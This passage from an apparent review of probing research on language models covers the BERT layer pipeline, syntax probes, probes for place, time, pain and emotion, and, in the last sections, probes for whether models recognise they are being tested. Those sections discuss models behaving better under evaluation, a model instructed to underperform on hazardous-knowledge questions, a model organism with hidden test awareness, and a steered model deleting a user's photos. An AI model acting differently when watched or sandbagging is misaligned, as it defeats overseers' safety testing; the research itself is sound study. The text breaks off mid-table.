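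The expected layer has another weakness, unrelated to length. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that for all eight original tasks, the largest gain came in the first four of BERT-large's 24 layers, and for six of them in the first. The tasks differed mainly in how widely the remaining gains were spread. Suppose that three quarters of a task's gain comes from layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over all 24 layers, whose average layer number is 12.5. Its expected layer is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12.5, or about 3.9. If only half the gain comes from layer 1, the expected layer is about 6.8. The network therefore seems to handle the second task about three layers later, even though layer 1 contributes most to both.

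Niu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the expected layer and the pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues had also used a second measure, based on how much weight a probe gives each layer when it can use all of them. Its correlation with the pipeline order was only 0.32, which could easily arise by chance with eight tasks. Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best. They consider it equally possible that BERT holds surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side in all its layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

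They also reanalysed a second study from 2019, in which Jawahar and colleagues had reported surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper ones. Surface properties such as sentence length did peak in early layers, but the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peaked between layers 6 and 9. For the syntactic and semantic tasks alone, the rank correlation between type of task and best layer was just 0.27.

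### Tasks that a lookup table can solve

The eight tasks also differ in how much context they require. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets and counted the test items whose span appears in the training data with only one label, so that a simple lookup could solve them. The table shows one dataset for each of the eight tasks.

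| Task | Test items that lookup could solve |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98% |
| Named entities | 71% |
| Phrase types | 45% |
| Dependency labels | 38% |
| Coreference | 37% |
| Semantic roles | 32% |
| Semantic proto-roles | 5% |
| Relations between nouns | 3% |

This is close to the order of the pipeline, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the order in which Niu and colleagues list the tasks. The lookup figures show that the words themselves determine the answer more often in the "early" tasks than in the later ones. An order from simple to complex would look much the same as an order from syntax to meaning. The figures do not prove that memorisation produced the pipeline, because an item that a probe can solve from word vectors adds nothing to the gains of later layers.

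Ray Choudhury and Kalra tested whether the lookup items had hidden a difference between trained and untrained networks. They probed the top layer of BERT and of a copy with random weights, then removed the test items that lookup could solve. On parts of speech, a linear probe's accuracy fell to 82% for BERT and 17% for the random copy. We calculate from their reported reductions that the original accuracies were about 97% and 62%, so removing these items widened BERT's lead from about 34 percentage points to 64. Part of this increase was to be expected, because a probe on a random network has little to use except word identity, and the filter removes exactly the items for which word identity is enough.

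BERT's lead over the random copy did not become large on every task. One task was to decide whether two words in a standard newspaper corpus have any direct grammatical link. On the remaining items, a linear probe scored 64% for BERT and 63% for the random copy. A probe with a hidden layer scored 87% for BERT and 80% for the random copy.

### Syntax without familiar words

A probe for syntax can also use the meanings of words. In "The dog chased the ball", a probe could identify "dog" as the subject because dogs chase things and balls do not. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes such clues by testing probes on nonsense sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes were first trained on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. To make the nonsense sentences, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell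 took sentences with known parse trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings, keeping the grammatical structure the same.

One of their probes predicted which words are directly linked in the parse tree. On the nonsense sentences, the share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The other probe predicted the number of steps between words in the tree. The researchers compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

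The probes had therefore relied partly on familiar words. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. Training on ordinary sentences does not teach a probe to ignore meaning. A fairer test would also train it on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do this. Unfamiliar words may also disrupt the network's own processing. The probes' reliance on familiar words means that the "syntactic" tasks behind the pipeline claim may not measure syntax alone, so locating those tasks in early layers does not necessarily locate syntax there.

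### Distance and depth in controlled sentences

Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of different lengths from existing datasets, where long links may also differ from short ones in other ways. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, instead generated 80,000 sentences to control distance. They trained probes on ordinary text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and tested whether the probes linked a subject to its verb. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link without changing its type. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

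Distance usually increases with syntactic depth, the number of steps from a word to the root of the parse tree. The researchers used two constructions to separate them. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", each subject is the same distance from its verb, but the later clauses are deeper. Accuracy fell with depth but recovered somewhat for the last clause. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, while "mouse" and "moves" are far apart. The probes did best on the deepest link, so distance mattered more than depth in this construction.

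The probes also made mistakes in simple sentences. They often linked the verb to the nearer noun when a phrase such as "by the cat" separated the verb from its subject. The predictability of the words made little difference. This need not conflict with the results for nonsense words, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, unlike an invented one.

These experiments show that distance lowers a probe's score even when the type of link stays the same, but not whether the network or the probe is responsible. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probes may have learned to favour links between neighbours. The same doubt applies to the expected layers in Slobodkin and colleagues' study, which trained each probe on the full mixture of lengths and separated the lengths only for testing. Training on data that crosses length with type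 of link would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Current models

Researchers still often treat the pipeline as settled. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) presents it as background. Evidence from newer models supports only part of it, because meaning is easiest to detect in the middle layers but syntax does not have a separate early stage.

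*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to detect, most commonly in the middle layers. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models and usually found the best layer in the first half of the network. Across their whole benchmark, however, scores on none of their three kinds of syntax probe were a statistically significant predictor of how reliably a model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The layer where a syntax probe does best may therefore be weak evidence of which layers produce a model's grammatical behaviour.

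Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They paired sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and also paired sentences with their paraphrases. They then measured whether sentences close together in the model's activations have partners that are also close together, on a scale where 0 means no relation. The score for shared syntax was above 0.7 in every layer, while the score for shared meaning was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. The researchers say this partially confirms the pipeline.

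Simplicity could explain much of this difference. A word's part of speech is often clear from the word itself, so sentences with matching parts of speech in matching positions can have similar activations before the network has parsed anything. Recognising a paraphrase requires combining different words in a different order. No sentence had more than ten words, so length could not have had much effect, but the study also cannot show whether the pattern holds over longer distances.

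Acevedo and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from partly separating the two kinds of information. They averaged the activations of sentences with the same syntax and removed the component along that average. A probe's accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech fell from 85% to 10%, while success at matching sentences to their paraphrases by their activations rose slightly, from 85% to 90%. Removing a similar average for meaning, computed from translations into six languages, lowered paraphrase matching to 66% and left the syntax probe at 85%. Syntax and meaning can therefore be partly distinct in a model without occupying successive layers.

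*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) uses no probes and reports a pattern like the pipeline in the geometry of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. In the early layers, the tokens it describes as repelling magnets are overwhelmingly function words, such as "the" and "of", which the paper takes as a sign of early syntactic processing. But function words are also the most frequent words in English, so the early layers may be separating common words from rare ones.

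## Do probes for place, time, pain and emotion find more than word associations?

Just as a probe for syntax can rely on what words mean, a probe for meaning can rely on which words tend to occur together. Texts that mention Lisbon also mention Portugal, the Atlantic and the euro, so a probe could estimate Lisbon's longitude from these associations alone. Researchers have used probes to argue that language models represent places, dates, emotions and pain. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four of these analyses on simple word vectors instead of a language model and got many of the same results.

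### The original claims

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, reported evidence that language models learn coherent representations that reflect the real world, rather than a mass of superficial statistics. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.84 for year of death. For places within New York City, it was 0.36. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly and have the basic ingredients of a world model. They conjectured, but did not claim to show, that the models use these ingredients for inference.

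Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report in *The Pain Axis* that each of 25 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, has a direction for pain in its activations. They say this direction is distinct from fear and from negative emotion in general, and that it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. They also report that adding it to the activations changes the model's choices. They do not claim that the models consciously feel pain.

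Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for 171 emotion words. They claim that directions in the model's activations encode broad emotion concepts that carry over between contexts. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), moving the activations along these directions also changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions". As *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) explains, the term leaves open whether Claude feels anything.

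In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's embeddings of early texts from its embeddings of late ones and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. The ranking roughly followed the texts' true dates, and the researchers present this result as further support for Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion about space and time.

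### Word vectors as a floor

A static word embedding gives each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain that common methods compress a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

P(i, j) is how often the two words occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each word occurs. The entry is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance. Words with similar rows in this table get similar vectors.

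Barenholtz represented each name, sentence or story by the average of its words' vectors and used the same type of linear probe as the original study. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, and "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". A probe on these averages can therefore use only which words appear and which other words they usually appear with. Its accuracy is a lower bound on what word associations can predict, and a language model may exceed it just because it has learned richer associations from more text.

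| Case | Measure | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.78 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Pain against control sentences | AUROC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 (25 models) |
| Twelve emotions in stories | AUROC | 0.84–0.88 | No score on these stories |

The ranges cover GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText word vectors. To see what the place probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place's name changes with the place's longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places were closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words refers to a coordinate, but for some of the words Barenholtz found, similarity to place names correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

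### Sorting places by country

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe could produce a map that the model does not have. Suppose the activations contain a separate feature for each country. The probe can give each feature a weight equal to that country's average latitude, so that it predicts this latitude for every place in the country. The activations would encode only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

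The R² of such a probe is the share of the variance that lies between countries:

η² = variance between countries / total variance

Barenholtz found that country explains 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude (η² = 0.96 and 0.97). A predictor given only the country therefore reaches an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the language models achieved. Similarly, century accounts for 99.6% of the variance in year of death, because deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole dataset.

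Barenholtz then subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what remained. Within countries, the correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation was 0.12 or less for all three models. Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better than GloVe mostly at identifying the right country or century, and that richer word associations should also improve this.

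But a noisy map or timeline would also give low correlations within groups. The predictions of a well-calibrated regression have the form ŷ = R²y + e, where y is the true value, both are measured from their average, and the noise e has R²(1 − R²) times the variance of y. If the noise has nothing to do with the groups, the correlation within them should be

r = √( R²(1 − η²) / (R²(1 − η²) + 1 − R²) )

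The table compares this with the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

| | R² for latitude | Expected r within countries | Measured r | R² for year of death | Expected r within centuries | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

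For latitude, every measured value is lower than a noisy map would produce, so the probes do sort countries better than they arrange the places inside them. For year of death, the measured values are almost exactly what a noisy timeline would produce. Llama-2's typical error is 95 years, which makes it nearly impossible to put people from one century in order. The within-century result therefore can't show that the models represent only the century in which a person died.

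An ordinary probe also underestimates how much information Llama-2's activations contain about position within a country. Its weights mainly distinguish countries, because that reduces its error most. When Barenholtz residualised the activations on country and trained a new probe, R² fell to 0.01 or less, as it must when country accounts for nearly all the variance. But the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the word vectors could predict beyond country lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of this within-country information is therefore not linearly predictable from the word vectors, although Barenholtz does not report how well the word vectors themselves would perform after the same correction.

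### Predicting places on an unseen continent

Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Every representation did worse than predicting the average coordinates of the test places. For the Americas, the median error in longitude was over 140 degrees for both language models and both sets of word vectors. The language models did somewhat better on time than on place. When Barenholtz withheld whole periods of history, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the word vectors.

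Failing on an unseen continent does not prove that a model has no map, because the map may be curved. Karkada and colleagues studied what happens if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

They proved that the main directions in the word vectors are then waves (sines and cosines of position). For example, the months of the year form a circle, and a linear probe can recover a historical year by adding several waves. If a sum of waves fits places on four continents, we have no reason to expect it to fit places on a fifth.

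This result also weakens the distinction between maps and word associations. If nearby cities appear together in text more often than distant ones, a method that learns only from co-occurrence can learn real geographical structure. A probe that performs well on word vectors may therefore have found more than country labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark used an easier test, in which they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Lower is better, and random predictions would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was withheld. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence for a map, because features for regions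 larger than a country could also explain it. Barenholtz did not run this test on word vectors, so we don't know whether word associations would do as well.

### When the vector already identifies the place

An average of word vectors doesn't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with.

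| | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 on year of death. So fixed associations can support most of the decoding once someone has identified the place or person. But Barenholtz made that identification for the article vectors, whereas the language models must disambiguate a name like "Paris" with no other information. Wikipedia was also both the training text for the article vectors and the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats the result as proof that associations can be enough, not as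 a fair comparison with the language models.

Two probes with equal R² can also differ greatly in precision. R² squares each error, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can outweigh thousands of small improvements. Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors.

The language models' advantage over averaged word vectors also comes from processing the names, since averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over each name gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.52 for year of death. Having more numbers per name does not explain the advantage. When Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's activations to 300 dimensions, as in the word vectors, R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. The amount of training text may still matter, because GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the text from that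 of the architecture.

### How subtraction separates pain from fear

Tagliabue and colleagues' main dataset has 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", and 100 control sentences. The controls cover fear ("The footsteps behind me get closer"), negative emotion, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. To find the pain direction, they subtract the average activations for all the controls from the average for the pain sentences, after removing the main directions in which the controls vary.

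An independent review used keywords to separate the two groups of sentences, reached an AUROC of 0.73, and concluded that the pain direction does not merely detect vocabulary. The keyword test was too weak to support that conclusion, because averaged word vectors reach 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. The language models still do better, and their advantage is clearer when the comparison sentences describe intense positive experiences, which the word vectors separate from pain with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71.

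Tagliabue and colleagues also found little similarity between the directions for pain and fear. Much of this follows from how they built the pain direction. Suppose that painful, frightening and otherwise negative sentences all share a component g for distress, and that each category also has a component of its own. Measured from the neutral sentences, the averages are

pain = g + p, fear = g + f, negative emotion = g + e, bad events = g + w, bodily sensation = b

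The average of the five controls is 0.6g + 0.2(f + e + w + b), so subtracting it from pain leaves

0.4g + p − 0.2(f + e + w + b)

Subtracting fear and the other controls removes most of the distress from the pain direction, which then points slightly away from what is specific to fear. Suppose all the components have the same length and lie at right angles. With the same activations, the cosine similarity between pain and fear is 0.50 when the researcher subtracts only neutral sentences from both, and 0.12 when the researcher also subtracts fear and the other controls from pain.

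The real figures are very close to this. In the current version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues report an average similarity between pain and fear of 0.12 with their original method and 0.58 with neutral sentences as the common baseline. For pain and negative emotion, the figures are 0.21 and 0.77. They acknowledge that the original values depend on the construction. For word vectors, the similarity between pain and fear also rises, from between −0.01 and 0.05 with the first method to between 0.54 and 0.61 with the second. The low similarity found with the original method is therefore weak evidence that the models represent pain as a distinct state.

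### What word vectors do not explain about pain

Barenholtz's work prompted Tagliabue and colleagues to run their own tests with word vectors. They had already scored 420 short conversations along the pain direction. In some of these the user insults or manipulates the model, and in others the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, conversations in which the user harms the model scored on average 1.03 standard deviations higher than those about the user's suffering. In four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

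They also changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The score fell from 0.58 to 0.12, although the words were almost the same. The models' activations therefore depend on who is being insulted, which an average of word vectors can hardly represent.

It is less clear whose harm the direction tracks. The gap between harm and suffering was still 0.98 when Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles and read the activations just before the user's turn. It also persisted when the character about to reply was a talking teapot. The researchers say the direction may respond to harm aimed at whoever speaks next.

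The word vectors produce no behaviour, so they have no bearing on the experiments that alter activations. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, in 75% of trials it chose a button that deletes the user's photos over one that does nothing. It did so in 13% of trials with a random direction and never without an added direction. When the alternative was to turn on a lamp, the model chose deletion in 83% of trials with the pain direction and 10% with a sadness direction.

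The pain direction thus affects choices in a way that these other directions do not fully reproduce, but this does not show that it works like pain. Pain would normally motivate seeking relief, yet the altered model was less likely than the unaltered model to press a button described as relieving its pain. On 52% of prompts, it also named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse.

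### Banning the emotion word

Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude never to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms in a story, so that the directions would reflect emotion concepts rather than the words for them. But the stories can still use other words associated with the emotion. Their example for "desperate" is a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Words like "arrest" often occur near "desperate" in other texts, so their vectors are close to the vector for "desperate".

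The arithmetic of averaging explains why the ban has so little effect. If d is the direction for an emotion and a story has n words with vectors w₁ to wₙ, the story's score is

d · (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n = (d · w₁ + … + d · wₙ)/n

Removing one emotion word from a 150-word story removes only one of 150 terms, and the others can still add up to a high score.

The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated from the same prompt with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, while always guessing the most common emotion gives 11%. Barenholtz also built directions from only the vectors of the twelve emotion words. These reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 for directions built from stories. The vector for "grief" therefore already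 points towards the words used in stories about grief.

The result also holds for text that was not written to avoid banned words. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. Probes separated Keeman's scenes without emotion words almost perfectly, but these scenes have the same weakness, since an urn and an untouched plate are themselves associated with grief.

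Barenholtz's comparison does not measure how much Claude adds, because nobody has scored Claude on these stories. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) comes closer by comparing the layers of one model, Gemma 2 27B, on 205,200 new stories written by Claude. In a late layer, one main axis of the emotion directions correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. For how calm or excited each emotion is, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so this distinction depends much more on processing in context. Hollowell does not count it as replicated, though, because it appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included.

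### Results that would favour a map

Barenholtz recommends testing cases in which a property conflicts with the associations of the words. The cleanest version keeps the words the same and changes only their order. "Arvel is north of Brask, and Brask is north of Corin" puts Arvel farthest north, while "Corin is north of Brask, and Brask is north of Arvel" puts Arvel farthest south. Both sentences have the same averaged word vector, so a probe on that vector cannot do better than chance. If a probe on the activations recovers the positions of invented towns in new arrangements, the model must have computed those positions from the text.

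Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used 61 everyday objects in prompts such as "The cup is above the table". The objects' names do not reveal their positions, and linear probes identified the spatial relations almost perfectly. But a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above" in the prompt. They also found that adding the activation directions for "above" and "right" gives nearly the direction for "above and right", at least within a few main dimensions, but averaged word vectors would tend to add up in the same way. A probe's success would be harder to explain by vocabulary if the model had to infer the position from several sentences.

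Sofroniew and colleagues' graded scenarios have a similar advantage for emotions, because only one quantity changes and the wording stays nearly the same. Averaged word vectors cannot explain an emotion score that rises or falls appropriately with that quantity.

Interventions can test whether a model uses its representation of place or time as a map or timeline. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. This shows that the neuron influences the dates the model predicts, but associations with each decade could produce the same effect. A stricter test would change the activations along the latitude direction but keep the country the same, then ask about climate, the length of a summer day and which of two cities is farther north. If the model uses a map, all the answers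 should shift together by amounts that fit the new latitude.

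## Do probes for test awareness and reasoning type read meaning or format?

Prompts differ in layout as well as vocabulary. Exam questions often have lettered options and user requests rarely do, so a probe may identify a prompt's source without detecting its meaning. This is a particular problem for research on test awareness. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, safety tests will overstate how safe it is, so researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model has recognised a test. But many tests of language models look like exams, so a probe may detect the exam format rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

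### The first evidence for test awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that Llama-3.3-70B internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use (deployment). They built their preferred probe from 203 direct questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the average activations at one answer from those at the other. They used the resulting direction to score 400 other prompts.

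The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe was not simply exploiting spurious correlations. These baselines are too weak to support that conclusion, because Noël's word-based classifier reached 0.993 on the same benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues also picked the best of 80 layers using these prompts, but tested the random direction only at that layer.

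Most of their other datasets contained only one class. Maths and science benchmark questions were all labelled as evaluation, and two collections of instructions and user queries were all labelled as deployment. Some of the user queries the probe misclassified looked like benchmark problems, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

The probe also classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like, depending on the set. The researchers took this as a sign that such tests seem artificial to the model. Format could explain the 94% for one set, which consists of multiple-choice questions. It less obviously explains the difference between two sets of short role-play scenarios, at 37% and 81%.

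An intervention gave the probe little support. The researchers told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a note telling the model that it was deployed and did not need to fear a shutdown recovered 83%.

### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a 2×2 dataset to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover academic subjects, school science and school maths. The ordinary prompts in conversational format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. To make ordinary prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite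 ShareGPT prompts as benchmark questions. The evaluation prompts in conversational format were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT prompts. Devbunova matched the two sets on length, which left 1,076 prompts per class. Length could therefore be of little use to the standard probe, which was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT prompts. A second probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using the last token at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

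| Prompts | Intended context | Standard training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe was responding to the benchmark template rather than to formal language.

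A confound can hide an effect as well as create one, and a flaw in the rewrites at first hid part of this effect. The language model sometimes filled in an answer or began a solution, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of these early rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%. The position of the activations may have contributed to the low share, because an answer at the end of a prompt changes the last token.

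The 94.5% is strong evidence that the standard probe relies on format, but weaker evidence that it fails to detect test awareness. A model might reasonably infer that a user's question is a test if it has four lettered options. The probe would then correctly detect the model's inference even though it misclassified the source of the prompt.

### Does crossed training repair the probe?

The dataset does not establish Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, because each evaluation cell has its own sources. After crossing, format no longer predicts the label, but the source still determines it completely. A probe could get every item right by recognising MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual and treating everything else as deployment.

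The MuTual result makes this explanation more likely. The first line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test when the rest of the dialogue and the question are missing. Devbunova calls it an approximation. The standard probe's 0% on these lines is therefore not clearly a failure, and the second probe's 100% is suspiciously high. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two cells used in standard training.

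The rewritten user prompts have similar problems. A language model wrote all of them and none of the real benchmark questions, so a probe could classify them as deployment by the model's phrasing. Devbunova tested the second probe on a random 20% of the data. Unless the split kept each prompt with its rewrite, about 80% of the test rewrites had their originals in the training set.

A stricter test would hold out whole sources, which requires at least two sources in every cell. For example, a probe could be trained on MMLU, ARC and ShareGPT, then tested on GSM8K and another collection of user prompts. The same language model should also rewrite the benchmark questions. High accuracy on the new sources would rule out features peculiar to the training sources as the explanation.

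Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from new sources, the harmful-request benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. But real users also make harmful requests, so the model may not have recognised these prompts as tests either.

### Probes that never saw the sources

The standard probe also differs from the one Nguyen and colleagues preferred, which was trained on answers to direct questions instead of benchmarks and user prompts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) followed that method more closely in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They built directions from contrastive prompts in ten Gemma models and tested them on Devbunova's crossed dataset. AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer, but the average over all layers and models was only about 0.51. The best layer was the second in one 4-billion-parameter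 model and the 33rd in its instruction-tuned version. As with Noël's random directions, picking the best layer can make even a meaningless direction score above chance.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built similar probes from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, though probes at several layers scored below chance. The training pairs controlled for format, but the test set did not, because all its deployment prompts came from a collection of user conversations and all its evaluation prompts from an honesty benchmark.

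Nayan and colleagues present another result as evidence that the representation does not depend on format. They trained a probe on the 400-prompt benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues had used and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The rewrites reduced one model's accuracy at recognising tests from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. However, the rewrites added the same instructions or the same announcement of a test to every prompt and kept the words that had separated the two classes, so a probe that relied on those words would also have scored well.

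### One ability or several?

Nayan and colleagues also compared 37 open models on six measures, including how well a model could tell test transcripts from real conversations when asked. On that measure, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the crossed dataset, the highest score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the transcripts fell to chance. Gemma-2-9B, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognize tests therefore came from recognizing the format.

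Of the 15 correlations between the six measures, only one was significant. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their answers less when the researchers reframed harmful requests (rank correlation −0.79). Recognition of transcripts correlated only weakly with performance on the crossed dataset (−0.18) and with the probe score (−0.11). The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely related things: a signal in the activations, the model's stated judgement, and how easily rewording changes that judgement.

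Noisy measurements could also produce such weak correlations. The correlation that researchers observe is approximately

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Noël found a reliability of 0.018 for four models and a single pair of prompts. At that reliability, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of no more than 0.13. Reliability is probably higher across 37 very different models, but we can't conclude from the weak correlations alone that the abilities are separate. Because the correlations are weak, though, a model's probe score is a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour.

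### Taking the label from the model

All these datasets label a prompt by its source or intended purpose, not by whether the model recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to supply that label itself, by printing § in its answer when it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The table shows how often it printed § for each description of its situation that the researchers gave it.

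| Prompts | Told nothing about testing | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
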